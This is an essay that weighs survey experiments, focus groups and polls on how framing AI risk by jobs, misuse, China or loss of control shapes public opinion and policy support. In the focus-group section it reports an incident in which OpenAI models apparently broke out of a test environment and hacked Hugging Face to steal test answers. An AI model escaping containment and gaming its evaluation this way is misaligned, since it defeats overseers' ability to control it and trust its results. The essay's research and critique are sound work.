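Blue Rose Research also tested more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. It measured how much each video increased support for Democrats and compared the results by topic. Populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics, though the slides don't include an average effect.

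The firm's sample script warns that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and accuses large corporations of wanting to fire everyone and keep the profits. It promises people who lose their jobs to AI a new job, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, all paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. Any of these elements could have moved viewers. Many people would like free healthcare whether or not they worry about AI, so a good result for the whole script is weak evidence that the warning about jobs works.

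Support for Democrats is also a different outcome from support for AI safety rules. A viewer might switch parties because of the healthcare promise without changing their view of safety tests, or come to favour safety tests and still vote Republican. A video that ties AI to one party could even act as a group cue and make the other party's voters less willing to regulate AI, and a measure of support for Democrats would not detect that effect.

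The comparison of topics is probably more reliable than the score of any one video. For Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), the firm tested 21 messages on 5,474 people, or about 260 people per message if each person saw only one. If the AI videos had audiences of that size and voters were evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between two videos would be roughly

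1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 260) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points, before any statistical adjustment. Averaging many videos on the same topic would remove much of that noise.

### Is it just party research?

*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls the slides a Democratic messaging document that passes for a neutral picture of public opinion. It objects that the choice between workers and tech companies assumes one side must lose for the other to gain. It also says that the claim about 75% of jobs has no credible basis, and that the firm was therefore "optimizing disinformation".

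ITIF is right that the research had a partisan purpose and that the forced choice was loaded. But a partisan purpose doesn't invalidate a randomized experiment. A firm that wants to win elections has good reason to find out which videos work, although it is also free to choose which results to publish.

Some of the other criticisms are weaker. ITIF says the poll primed people with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views, but according to the slides, that question came from a December 2025 survey, three months before the questions about AI and jobs. ITIF also accuses the firm of burying an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. That result is on the same slide as the one ITIF says overshadowed it, in which 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. ITIF doesn't mention a differently worded question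 on that slide, on which pessimists led by 39% to 18%.

The objection to the 75% figure matters most for campaigners. A video that makes an extreme prediction may well persuade people, but its success is weak evidence of how a defensible forecast would do.

### A plain warning that jobs will go

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a plainer message in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three short texts. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineering to nursing. The texts dated the arrival of this technology to 2026, 2030 or 2060.

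According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for limits on automation, money for retraining or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Readers of the three texts, taken together, were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

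The title of UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is misleading, since the warnings did raise worry. The release adds that only the 2060 text did so significantly on its own, perhaps because a distant date seemed more credible. That is possible, but a result that passes the significance threshold isn't necessarily different from two that narrowly miss it.

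The study had about 610 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect on support for policies. A typical persuasive effect is about five points. For a measure that half the public supports, the margin of error is about six points when comparing two dates and between four and five when comparing all three texts with the control group.

These results are still some evidence against simply replacing extinction warnings with job-loss warnings. Roniger's articles about catastrophe raised support for a federal regulator, while Menon and Zhang's warnings about work did not raise support for any policy they measured. However, the two experiments asked about different policies, and a basic income costs taxpayers far more than a regulator does.

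### A larger experiment in three countries

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that a pessimistic message about work did affect one broad policy question. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, having registered their plan in advance. A control group read nothing. The others read one of three statements by a fictional politician:

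- **Optimistic:** AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs, so the government should promote them.
- **Pessimistic:** they will destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, so the government should protect workers.
- **Balanced:** the future is uncertain, so the government should do both.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they took in far more of it than a voter does from a typical advertisement. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and why. In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

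| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement is slightly larger than the typical effect in Coppock's review. It was mainly on support for the general idea that politicians should do something. When participants chose specific policies, support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Support for taxing robots, however, was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

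When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they could no longer detect any of these effects on policy views. Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, and the smaller sample made small effects harder to detect. But a campaign that relied on a single exposure would have had little measurable effect by then.

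The petitions were real ones on the website Change.org. About 43% of participants said they would sign one, and about 3% of the sample did. In numbers of people, that is roughly

0.43 × 11,418 ≈ 4,900 who said they would sign, and 0.03 × 11,418 ≈ 340 who signed

or one signature for every fourteen promises. The survey company allowed a link to the petitions only at the end of the survey, which probably cost some signatures. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so they could test only whether the statements changed people's willingness to sign.

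The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, which fits the paper's subtitle, that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what campaigners mean by a jobs message, neither increased willingness nor significantly reduced it.

### Why AI had not yet divided people

Battiston and colleagues wanted to explain why a technology that most people expected to destroy jobs had not become a bitter political issue. Part of their answer is that the statements weakened people's existing views. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses, but mostly if they had started out optimistic. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had started out pessimistic. A politician who took an extreme position would therefore have moved voters towards the middle.

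Battiston and colleagues define polarization as a shift towards the optimistic and pessimistic petitions and away from the balanced one, rather than a wider gap between parties. The balanced petition gained support overall, but polarization increased in a few groups, including people over 65 and workers whose jobs were most exposed to AI. The researchers also found no significant difference in the statements' effects by political ideology, which Coppock's work on parallel persuasion would predict.

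They offer two further reasons for politicians' silence. Nobody knew who would win or lose from AI in the long term, so parties could not tell which voters to court. Fear of job losses also did little to increase demand for the remedies that parties already offered, such as redistribution.

This is a plausible account of 2024, but the experiment tested voters, not parties, so the politicians' motives are an inference. The speaker was also fictional. The same speech from a real party leader would also have acted as a group cue, and in 2026 many candidates began to campaign on AI and data centers.

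### What the midterm advertisements were about

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and has money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has money from Anthropic.

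Ads funded by AI super PACs were a poor test of any AI frame. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First also funded ads that seemed to support or criticize Trump depending on the audience.

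Candidates and their allies talked about technology more openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), a count by a group that campaigns against big technology companies, found ads about technology in 136 federal and governors' races between July and October. Democrats ran them in 125 races and Republicans in 28. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Other ads promised to protect children, warned of AI's dangers or called for a pause on data centers.

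In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews's ads portrayed Graham as more interested in promoting the president's data center than in lowering the cost of living.

The count can't show how often candidates warned about jobs or extinction, because the search phrases Tech Oversight listed, such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", include none about either subject. The group argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so such a widespread choice must mean that the message works. This is some evidence, but campaigns also copy one another and have concerns besides persuasion. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) relays a Politico report that strategists in three leading House races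 had advised candidates to avoid the topic of AI regulation for fear of the industry's money. A message may therefore have been rare because candidates feared that money, not because it failed to persuade.

### What can the results show?

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that all 11 targets of two populist AI groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. That total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

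Public First is a better comparison because it backed candidates of both parties. The Democrats on Gage's list won, and all but one of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican and Leading the Future supported the Democrat, who won. Party explains these results better than either network's position on AI.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary, so the national swing between parties could not decide the result. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of it.

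Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known at the time to have lost had records favouring rapid AI development. To judge whether those records contributed to the losses, we need the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats. If the share was similar among them, the records probably made no difference.

Polls about voters' motives also appear to conflict. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had called data centers a top issue. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal in which AI came last, at 1%, among the reasons for people's votes. Before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) noted that fewer than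 0.5% of voters had named AI or data centers as their most important issue in response to an open-ended question.

These figures are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The exit poll shows that many people cared about AI and data centers, and the other polls show that few would have ranked them first.

Commentators still disagree about how much AI affected the elections overall. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the evidence better, though anxiety about AI could have shifted the vote by a point or two without showing up in any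 of these figures.

The ballot measures are the clearest case because people voted directly on data centers, and they sided against development in 40 of 41 local contests. Those votes are a stronger outcome than any extinction message has produced in a test, but they concerned building projects near people's homes. Someone who voted no to keep their electricity bill down may have no opinion about safety tests or jobs.

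In late October, Democrats also bought $4 million of ads in four swing House districts to test voters' anxiety about AI (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Results from four hand-picked districts in a landslide election can't show what the ads achieved. A campaign could measure their effect by showing the ads in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and comparing the votes there with votes in the others.

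### Does worry about jobs help with catastrophic risk?

None of the experiments above tested Trippenbach and colleagues' hope that a message about jobs raises support for rules against catastrophe. Menon and Zhang's main policy questions were about work and welfare. Battiston and colleagues offered "stronger regulations" as an option, but this covered social media as well as AI, and they grouped it with breaking up large technology companies.

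Battiston and colleagues describe the most encouraging result, which comes from an experiment by Anelli and colleagues. Watching videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation raised workers' support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. So a threat to people's jobs can make them want to restrain the technology itself. That may not lead them to support rules on, say, AI systems that could help design weapons, since Coppock and Green found that changing people's minds on one issue often left their views on related issues unchanged.

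Whether concern about job loss carries over into support for AI safety rules probably depends on the rule. A pause on training more powerful systems might appeal to someone who fears for their job, because it would also delay layoffs. A safety test for dangerous capabilities would not save jobs. The plan in Blue Rose Research's script would compensate workers but let companies build any AI they wanted, and people with a guaranteed income might worry less about how fast AI advances.

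A direct test would randomly assign people to a jobs message or a control group and ask about safety rules as well as help for workers. It would have to be large. Suppose 70% of the control group already supports mandatory safety tests, and the jobs message raises that by 2.2 points, a third of the effect that the pessimistic statement had on demand for intervention. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, each group would need about

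2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.022² ≈ 6,800 people

which is more than twice the size of any group in the three-country experiment.

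## Do misuse, national-security or loss-of-control messages work better, and what makes them believable?

Campaigners who find jobs too small a subject and extinction too remote can still warn of catastrophe by talking about terrorists armed with AI, a race with China, or AI systems that escape human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the poll, published on 30 September, 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about harm from autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

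The question made people choose, so it doesn't show that the 52% were relaxed about autonomous agents. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since only 33% put agents first, the share who were concerned about survival but did not put agents first is at least

73 − 33 = 40%

The two options also differ in breadth. Harm by people using AI includes everything from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and many Americans have encountered the scams. The result is therefore weak evidence that a message about catastrophic misuse would work better than one about loss of control.

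### When the question supplies the catastrophe

The gap between misuse and loss of control nearly disappears when people don't have to judge how likely each danger is. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws. They described several harms and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties. Support was 70% if its AI gave instructions to a terrorist, 69% if the AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if it convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Only 43% wanted a penalty for bad study help, so people did not simply approve of every penalty.

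These questions measure blame for an event that has already happened in the scenario, so someone who thinks a rogue AI is far-fetched can still want its maker punished if one ever appears. Loss of control seems to fall short of misuse more in plausibility than in seriousness.

A voter survey from late September 2026 fits this reading. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if it were built. The second question assumed that superintelligence had been built, so a voter could give that answer and still doubt that anyone will ever build it. Mousicos reports only opinions, not reactions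 to competing messages, so the results can't show whether talking about superintelligence persuades anyone.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a misuse message, a loss-of-control message or a control group. Social Change Lab planned something close to this, and its funding appeal on Manifund listed AI warfare and surveillance among the harms it might test. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the essay that relays the trial's results, gives no score for either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were only in the middle of the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues.

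Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a study of British opinion with a large message-testing component, compared two arguments about misuse of AI by the powerful. Both called for reining in billionaires and wealthy corporations. One accused them of using AI to enrich themselves at the expense of jobs and wages, and the other accused them of using it to take over too many aspects of people's lives. Participants chose between one of these arguments and an argument for supporting innovators.

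Diffusion sorts the public into six groups by attitude. Its chart shows that among Alarmed Populists, the most populist group, 91% preferred the argument about wealth to the case for innovation, and 85% preferred the argument about takeover. Yet it concludes that the takeover argument did slightly better with this group. Among Market Optimists, the most pro-business group, the takeover argument did do better, with 42% preferring it to the case for innovation, compared with 31% for the wealth argument. Neither argument won consistently, and since both named the same villains, the comparison can't show how much of their appeal came from hostility to billionaires.

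### What does mentioning China do?

The same study includes a randomized test of a national-security frame. YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults for Diffusion and the Minderoo Foundation, and split them into three groups. It asked the first group how important it was that the United Kingdom develop its own AI capabilities. The second group's question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third group's added "before China does". The table shows the percentage of each group who answered "extremely" or "very" important.

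| Group (vote in 2024) | Neutral wording | United States wording | China wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53% | 63% | 55% |
| Reform UK | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Conservative | 59% | 69% | 70% |
| Labour | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Green | 39% | 59% | 31% |

Mentioning China hardly changed the overall figure, but it moved people towards both ends of the scale. The share answering "extremely important" rose from 25% to 32%, and the share answering "not very important at all" rose from 7% to 10%.

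Diffusion concludes that the China wording polarized people and that mentioning the wrong country to the wrong voters backfires. The first claim has reasonable support. With the neutral wording, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, were 11 points above Green voters. With the China wording they were 39 points above, so the gap widened by

39 − 11 = 28 points

The margin of error on that change is a little over 20 points, though the change is among the most striking of the study's many comparisons.

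The claim of a backfire is much weaker. About 6% of the sample had voted Green, so each wording reached fewer than 60 of them. The margin of error on the eight-point fall is at least

1.96 × √(2 × 0.39 × 0.61 / 58) ≈ 0.18

or 18 points. The added words also changed the question. A Green voter might want Britain to have its own AI without caring whether it beats China, and could give a lower answer without having reacted against anything.

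A bigger problem for safety campaigners is that the question was about building AI, not restraining it. Diffusion also includes a chart labeled as the same test applied to strong laws on AI, but the share answering "extremely important" matches the share for the question about building AI in 17 of the 18 combinations of group and wording, and differs by one point in the other. The chart appears to show the same data under a different label, so the study does not show how mentioning China affects support for regulation.

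Fear of China could plausibly lead people to support restrictions on AI or to oppose them. It is a reason to control exports of advanced chips, but it is also the industry's usual reason for moving fast. Diffusion mentions a parallel American study in which invoking China made working-class populists more supportive of domestic AI investment and put off free-market business voters. When Blue Rose Research made Americans choose between helping workers and outcompeting other countries, most chose helping workers, but the wording favoured that answer.

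Both implications came up in the American focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so in these groups, worrying about China did not mean supporting an unregulated race.

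A larger study suggests that this combination extends beyond a few focus groups. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, a design that randomly varies several features of a proposal to find out which ones people favour. On average, people preferred international rules to national ones, modestly for AI in workplaces and policing and more strongly for military AI. The experiment tested policies rather than warnings, but it gives campaigners some reason to think they can talk about military dangers without pushing people towards national rivalry.

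### A loss-of-control message on the dial

Diffusion also had its British participants listen to five messages about AI policy and turn a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment. They then gave each message a considered rating. A loss-of-control message on "preventing runaway risks", which argued for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now, did worst on the dial.

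| Message | Dial after ten seconds | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pay creators and require their consent | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator that can switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Give workers and unions a say | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control | 53.9 | 70.4 |
| Innovation with clear rules | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Diffusion exaggerates when it calls this message "the argument people do not engage with". It came fourth in the considered ratings, less than two points behind the message about workers and ahead of the one about innovation. Among Alarmed Populists, who make up about a fifth of the public, its average rating rose from 54 on the dial to 77 on reflection.

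The dial readings are also hard to interpret. During the workers' message, two of the six groups fell below the neutral mark of 50 when they heard that corporations wanted to replace British workers. Diffusion counted this as a success, reasoning that people were objecting to the prospect and not to the message. People who turned the dial down when they heard about runaway AI may also have been objecting to the prospect.

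The focus groups give better evidence of people's objections to the message. One participant called such warnings "scaremongering" and compared them to the fears about computers failing in the year 2000. Another thought that if AI caused trouble, "you can just turn it off". But the power to switch off unsafe systems was one of the most popular ideas in the study. When the message about an independent regulator reached its proposal, which included that power, every group's dial score rose by 11 to 18 points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

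The two reactions are consistent. People who assume that humans can always turn an AI off will find warnings about loss of control silly, and will think it obvious that AI should have an off switch. A campaigner could ask for the switch without first convincing them that an AI might resist being turned off.

Diffusion goes further and advises communicators never to describe AI itself as acting, which would rule out most loss-of-control messages. Its main evidence is an analysis of what 48 focus group participants said and whether they thought action on AI was still possible. Those who had given up talked more about machines outrunning people, while those who still wanted action talked more about the rich and powerful. That doesn't show that hearing about runaway machines makes people give up, because people who already feel powerless may describe the problem that way.

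### When a real incident replaced the warnings

Engagious tested its scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. The first-round script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

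The second script replaced the three men with a story from that summer. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Most participants had not heard about the hack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed to them like implausible fearmongering.

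The firm recommends telling the whole story in four steps:

1. **Present problems:** jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face incident.
3. **Future risks:** people using AI to cause catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. **Remedies:** six specific policies, including government tests for dangerous systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

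Apart from the incident, this order was Engagious' starting hypothesis, and the firm doesn't report testing the steps in any other order. The tests therefore don't show that opening with jobs works better than opening with the incident, though the order may be a good one.

The third step also combines misuse and loss of control, so the research can't show which of them people believed. The combination may still be useful to a campaigner, because someone who doubts that AI would turn on people by itself can worry about a person using it to seize power.

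In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some of the policies, such as giving residents more say over data centers, have obvious appeal for people who never think about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

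If support doesn't depend on fear of catastrophe, making catastrophe believable may add little support for these policies. It could matter more for policies that involve greater sacrifice. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but only 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A frightening message therefore has far more room to increase support for a halt.

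### How much weight can the focus groups bear?

Engagious does not name a client or say how many people took part. An organisation that wanted a case for safety rules may have paid for the work.

The number of participants matters even more. Suppose that each group had ten members and that each round used new people. The firm would then have compared 20 conservatives in July with 20 in August. If half of the first 20 found catastrophe plausible, the margin of error on the change would be about

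1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.31

or 31 percentage points, even if the participants were a random sample of conservatives. Members of a focus group also hear one another, so a single horrified person can influence the rest.

The other changes to the script also make the cause uncertain. The claim that AI is dehumanizing, which replaced the one about dumbness, scored much better, especially among liberals. Participants who agreed with the opening may have been more willing to believe what followed. The admission that the danger resembled science fiction may have prompted participants to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. It could have weakened an objection, or made the danger seem less real to some people while the incident made it seem more real to others.

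News coverage is a less likely explanation for the change. Engagious says the full extent of the incident emerged between the rounds, but Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) discussed the incident on 24 July, four days before the first session. Most participants in August still hadn't heard of it, so they probably hadn't arrived with new opinions about it, although other news about AI could have made them more anxious.

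### Messenger, evidence or frame?

Despite these problems, the focus groups point to an explanation that tests of competing frames tend to miss. Both scripts warned of catastrophe, but the messenger and the evidence changed between July and August. If conservatives rejected the warning in July and accepted it in August, the frame can't explain the difference.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. A warning from one of these leaders might sound like an admission against the speaker's interests, or like an advertisement for a powerful product. In Britain, Diffusion found that nobody in its five focus groups could name a credible British voice on AI.

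But distrust that widespread must include many liberals, and liberals found the three men's warnings fairly convincing. The conservatives may have been reacting to one of the three in particular, or to the idea of following technology executives' advice at all. Engagious presented the names together, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is right.

Distrust of companies may also matter less for policy support than for belief. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, but trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. Credibility doesn't always predict belief either. In Roniger's experiment, the fearful article seemed less credible than the others but raised perceived risk the most.

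To test messengers, researchers need to attribute the same words to different speakers. Toscano and Stone asked people whether they agreed with quotations from Altman, Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley and two advocates of rapid AI development, but removed the names to avoid biasing the answers. Sixty percent agreed with the Pope's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, and 38% agreed with Altman's claim that AI would speed up scientific progress. These figures measure only agreement with the words. Showing the names to a random half of the sample would also have measured how much each speaker raised or lowered agreement.

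The case for evidence is somewhat stronger, because it also explains reactions to other scripts. Engagious tested an optimistic script that argued against safety rules, and participants did not believe its promises of longer lives, more food and a booming economy, which were also conjecture. An executive's warning does not answer the British participant who would simply turn AI off, while a story about models escaping a test at least shows that containment can fail. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Social Change Lab found people more willing to act on harm happening now than on harm expected later, and an incident shows that part of the future danger is already here.

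If this is right, some of the comparisons between frames were unfair to extinction messages, which may have lost partly because they came with worse evidence. A message about children can refer to a teenager who died, and a message about jobs can refer to layoffs, while an extinction message has usually relied on a prediction or a list of worried experts. A fairer test would give each frame a true story of similar quality. Extinction messages would still be at some disadvantage, because no incident can demonstrate extinction, and hacking a company for test answers is far less serious than killing everyone.

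An experiment could separate the messenger from the evidence by randomly assigning people to a script with the executives' warnings, one with the incident, one with both or one with neither. Finding out whether liberals and conservatives respond differently would take a large sample. Suppose that the executives' warnings raise belief in catastrophic risk by eight points among liberals and not at all among conservatives, and that about half of each side believes in it to begin with. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about

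4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.08² ≈ 1,225 people

of each political side for each script. That comes to 4,900 people for the executives' warnings and the version with neither, and 9,800 for all four scripts.

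## Did the public become more worried, or more divided, after 2023?

Message tests measure the effect of a single warning, while polls that repeat a question over several years reflect the combined effect of every warning, product launch, scandal and speech in between. Few such polls exist, and Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only one point in time.

Comparing separate polls over time is risky because small changes in wording can look like changes in opinion. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. When YouGov (2026) asked about AI by name at the end of March, 45% were concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone who feared it should have said yes to the first question too. The four-point difference is a product of wording or chance, but it would look like a trend if the two polls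 were plotted on one line.

### Concern about extinction fell and then recovered

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. The November 2023 figures below come from YouGov (2023), the 2024 figure from the trade publication MarketingProfs, and the 2025 figures from YouGov (2025).

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total concerned |
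|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the 2026 poll. Most of the other polls were about the same size, so the margin on a difference between two of them is roughly

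3.8 × √2 ≈ 5.4 points

The ten-point fall to the end of 2024 and the nine-point recovery since then are both larger than that. Gallup (2026) found the same dip with a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

By spring 2026, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been three years earlier. This is also true if we count only people who gave an opinion, of whom 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in 2026.

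The series can't show whether the 2023 warnings raised concern, because its first reading came five days after the pause letter became public. It does show that concern fell in the eighteen months after the CAIS statement. If the 2023 coverage frightened people, much of the effect had worn off by the end of 2024.

The total stayed stable, but the ages of those who were worried also changed. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43% and 44%. These groups are small (283 and 209 people in 2026), but the changes are too large for chance alone to explain.

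Young adults seem to have become less afraid of extinction but more worried about other effects of AI. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI became more negative, particularly among the young. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that their concern about AI in daily life kept rising, as did their worry about job losses.

Workers' expectations about jobs also moved differently from concern about extinction. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of employed Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, just as concern about extinction was recovering. By spring 2026, the share expecting job losses had risen to 41%. Concern about extinction therefore doesn't just reflect people's general mood about AI, though the two often move together.

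### Who names AI without being asked about it?

YouGov's British series starts before 2023, so it is better suited to detecting an effect of the warnings. The share of respondents who picked robots or AI from a list of likely causes of extinction rose only from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, then rose ten points in 2023. This is the clearest rise in any series that spans the warnings, but ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 polls, so the warnings may not have caused it.

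Britons had not become more fearful of extinction in general. YouGov found that the share expecting an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten, while the share wanting the government to draw up realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose to 64%, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. Support for such plans had therefore risen 17 points before 2022, when hardly anyone was talking publicly about extinction from AI, and it rose much faster around the time of the warnings.

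The Existential Risk Observatory's tracking question is harder to answer because it gives participants no list of causes to choose from. The share who named AI, robots or computers among three possible causes of extinction was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in a later survey in 2026, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

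The Observatory gives a sample size of 300, so the rise from 7% to 34% is a rise from about 21 people to about 102. That is far beyond chance. The individual steps are less certain. For the latest one, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.07

or seven points on a rise of ten. The three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024, the year that included the CAIS statement, is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the increase came after that, at a time when the 2023 warnings were already old news.

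The title overstates what the survey measured. The Observatory recruited participants through Prolific and did not adjust the sample to match the national population. When YouGov (2025) gave a nationally representative sample the British list in August 2025, only 16% picked AI. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named it unprompted. Picking an answer from a list is usually easier than thinking of one, so Prolific users probably think about AI more than most Americans do. Many of them have also taken other surveys about AI.

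"Aware" is a doubtful word too, because the question measures whether AI comes to mind as one of the three likeliest causes of extinction. Someone who has read a great deal about AI and extinction but thinks nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are more likely causes would count as unaware. Otto, who reported the December 2025 survey for the Observatory, calls the method rough and says some participants did not take the questions seriously. He puts little weight on any single figure and more on the direction, which seems right. He also thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

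### The level of worry in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, Politico published a poll by the London research firm Public First (not the super PAC of the same name). According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of 2,064 adults said it was almost certain that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. When asked to choose, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue.

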